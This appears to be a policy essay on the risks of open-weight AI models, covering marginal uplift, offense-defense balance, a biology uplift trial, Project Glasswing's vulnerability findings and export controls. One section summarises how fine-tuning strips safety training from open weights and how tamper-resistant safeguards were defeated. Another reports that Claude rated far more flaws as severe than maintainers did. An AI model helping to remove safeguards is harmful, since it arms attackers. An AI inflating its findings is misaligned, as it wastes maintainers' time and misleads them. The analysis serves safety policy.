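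The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computers. A flat trend wouldn't rule out a sudden jump, which is what a black ball would be, but it is a good reason not to put cameras on everyone now. Bostrom also suggests much narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories. Governments could let a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does it, and a liberal society can monitor those companies without watching everybody.

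### What a model adds, and to whom

To judge a particular model, we need to know its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what attackers can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring this against what people can do with search engines, textbooks and closed models, and then assessing how well existing defences would work. They found that most earlier studies of misuse hadn't made this comparison, so the evidence was too thin to show what open models added.

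Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model and added little to what other open models could do. The test was serious, but OpenAI wanted to release the model it was testing.

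Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss risk that builds up over many releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, none looks alarming, but together they multiply that chance by about 2.6.

Defenders may also gain from whatever a model adds. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that the effect of publishing research depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway. Announcing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the maker can issue a fix for every copy. AI researchers borrowed this conclusion from computer security, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that it may not hold for AI. For example, nobody can patch the human immune system overnight as a company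 can patch a web browser.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some contests, including the search for software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find the same share of them independently, and defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and defenders haven't. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can expect to have 9 they can use. That number rises to 25 when each side finds half, then falls back to 9 when each finds 90%.

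| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if defenders repair a tenth of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 82 |

Better searching eventually favours defenders in the middle column, because they find most of the flaws that attackers find, but it never does in the last column. Giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws therefore makes software safer in the long run only if repairs keep up with the flaws found.

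The balance is different in biology, where defenders are slow. The first Covid vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and that was exceptionally fast. But attackers also face obstacles that hackers don't. They need materials, equipment and manual skill, and a failed experiment can set them back weeks. Spreading biological ability might do no visible harm for years and then cause an irreversible disaster, whereas spreading hacking ability will probably cause frequent damage that people can mostly repair.

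### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The volunteers worked without an instructor for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

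Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure. The difference is not significant, but the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

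Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% kept their cells alive, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

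Results from tests on a computer are much more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than novices using them. Knowing the right answer is evidently much easier than doing the laboratory work.

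The trial is weaker evidence about the models of 2026, because the volunteers got GPT-5 only in the seventh week and no randomised laboratory trial of newer models appears to have followed. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. A terrorist group could choose its most skilled members and take longer than eight weeks. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, and their task would have been harder if they had needed to obtain the materials or join the steps into one project.

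The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give most beginners a virologist's skills, but it can't show that publishing a 2026 frontier model would be safe. If open models trail closed ones by well under a year, anyone with enough hardware can already get whatever help the tested models gave, so future decisions about access concern only the additional help from newer models.

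### Weights that resist retraining

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had undone the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Access to weights also let Perplexity retrain DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese censorship. A safeguard that blocked all retraining would prevent changes like Perplexity's too, so researchers want one that protects only against particular dangers.

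Some researchers train a model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that safeguards trained this way survived hundreds of steps of retraining. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then tested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the retraining were enough to defeat safeguards that had looked durable.

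Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such material, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times larger, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts.

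Filtering also works better for biology than for hacking. Most people who want a model to write emails or software don't need it to have detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. But a programmer who wants secure code needs a model that can recognise insecure code, and an attacker can use the same skill.

### Mythos Preview and the chosen defenders

Since the same hacking skills help both attackers and defenders, a developer can give defenders access to a model first. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reports that about 50 organisations got access under Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places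 for about 150 more. The new partners included energy, water, health and communications organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

Large partners found many flaws during their head start. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. The internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

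Open-source software, much of it written by volunteers, has done worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a November count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 5,276 as real and distinct flaws. Of those flaws, 217 were fixed, or 4% of them and 0.6% of all the findings.

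The true number of repairs is probably higher. In September, Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger listed 202 repairs, while Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421. The ledger also can't include all the partners' work, since Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws by May. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* about the lack of detail. He wrote that something seemed "fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

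Many reports also take up maintainers' time for little benefit. Among the flaws that the ledger shows both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports. Poireault writes that Stenberg had examined 34 of them by early November, and that 19 of those weren't security flaws and six were confirmed as minor.

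Everyone outside the programme had to wait for others to repair their software. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating access in June. Partners had also agreed to keep their findings confidential, but Anthropic loosened those terms in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. After the June order, foreign defenders lost access to the newer Mythos 5.

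Some defenders must get access first, but that doesn't mean Anthropic should choose them. The Decoder points out that Anthropic sells a security product against the same kind of threat that Glasswing publicises. A public body could rank applicants by how many people an attack on them would harm, publish its reasons and hear appeals. It could also reserve places for allied governments and for volunteers whose code is widely used in other products. This would keep the security benefit of restricted access while reducing Anthropic's unchecked power over who gets protection.

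### What four to seven months allows

Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models matched restricted ones on hacking tasks after four to seven months. If that lag holds, defenders have about 120 to 210 days to make repairs. The first two figures in the following example are assumptions. Techzine gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw. For installation, the example uses three months, the typical time to patch exploited flaws according to a Moody's finding reported in an Infosecurity Magazine headline.

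| Step | Days needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted model finds the flaw | 30 | 30 |
| Experts confirm and report it | 30 | 60 |
| The maintainer writes a repair | 14 | 74 |
| Users install it | 90 | 164 |

If the open model arrives after seven months, users will have finished installing the repair 46 days earlier, but if it arrives after four, they will need another 44 days to finish. The industry's usual timetable for publishing flaws was also designed for slower attackers. Anthropic describes the convention as disclosing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Publishing a patch helps attackers find the flaw, so organisations that are slow to update may become less safe once the patch is out.

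The example follows a single flaw, but maintainers have thousands to fix. At the ledger's rate of 217 repairs in seven months, the remaining 5,059 would take more than 13 years. At the dashboard's rate of 421 in five months, they would take nearly five years. Many of the flaws are minor, so maintainers can reduce most of the danger sooner by fixing the worst first. Even so, three more months of secrecy would achieve little without more people to make repairs. Companies can fix their own code much faster, and Techzine reports that business customers used another Anthropic tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Paying open-source maintainers and giving them tools that write good repairs might therefore protect more people than extending the head start.

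The head start that began on 7 April would have ended between early August and early November if open models had kept to their usual lag. It may last longer, because the closed models' jump in April was unusually large and some Chinese developers have since reduced their newest models' hacking abilities. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expected rivals to have comparable models in six to 12 months. The Manhattan Institute's proposal to publish older models on a schedule could allow for this uncertainty by tying each release to the number of serious flaws defenders have repaired as well as to the date.

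For biology, even seven months is shorter than the time Covid vaccines took. Early access could help vaccine researchers, but it can't prepare a whole population. Protection, such as the clean air and disease monitoring in Buterin's d/acc, would have to be in place before the dangerous ability spread. A developer might have to withhold that ability for years until such defences existed, and no single company can make its competitors wait.

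### Controls on weights that are already public

Export controls can't recall model weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A ban on publishing weights would raise a constitutional question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is unsettled whether that protection extends to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no human can read.

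Governments can still control access to the hardware needed to run a model. Kimi K3 needs at least 20 expensive chips, so most criminals would have to rent them, and a data centre can check who its customers are. This protection is weaker for small models and will weaken further as hardware improves. A small distilled model may already be good enough for fraud, and it runs on a personal computer, which export officials don't monitor.

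Controls could also apply to the next model before its release. According to Just Security, export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to identify their users, and would do little about domestic misuse. Researchers at the International Center for Law & Economics want to drop export controls that don't work and keep a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread. Hugging Face had to use open models to analyse the break-in at the company, which supports the researchers' point about defence. But defenders' need for some open models doesn't show that every model is safe to publish.

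An article in Tech Policy Press also rejects bans on open models, but it would require their developers, like those of closed models, to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This is the better rule because it applies while the developer can still change the model or withhold it. Its main weakness is that an American law doesn't bind a developer in Beijing. But neither government gains when a lone attacker can shut down a hospital, and China's draft export bans on AI tools for attacking critical systems suggest that the two could agree on a narrow list of abilities that neither would let anyone publish.

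In biology, a country can act without waiting for that agreement. A company that makes DNA to order can check each sequence and customer, and refuse a dangerous request whichever model helped write it. This works only if every supplier does it, so governments would have to require it. They would need to inspect only a limited number of companies, and everyone else could keep their privacy and their open models.
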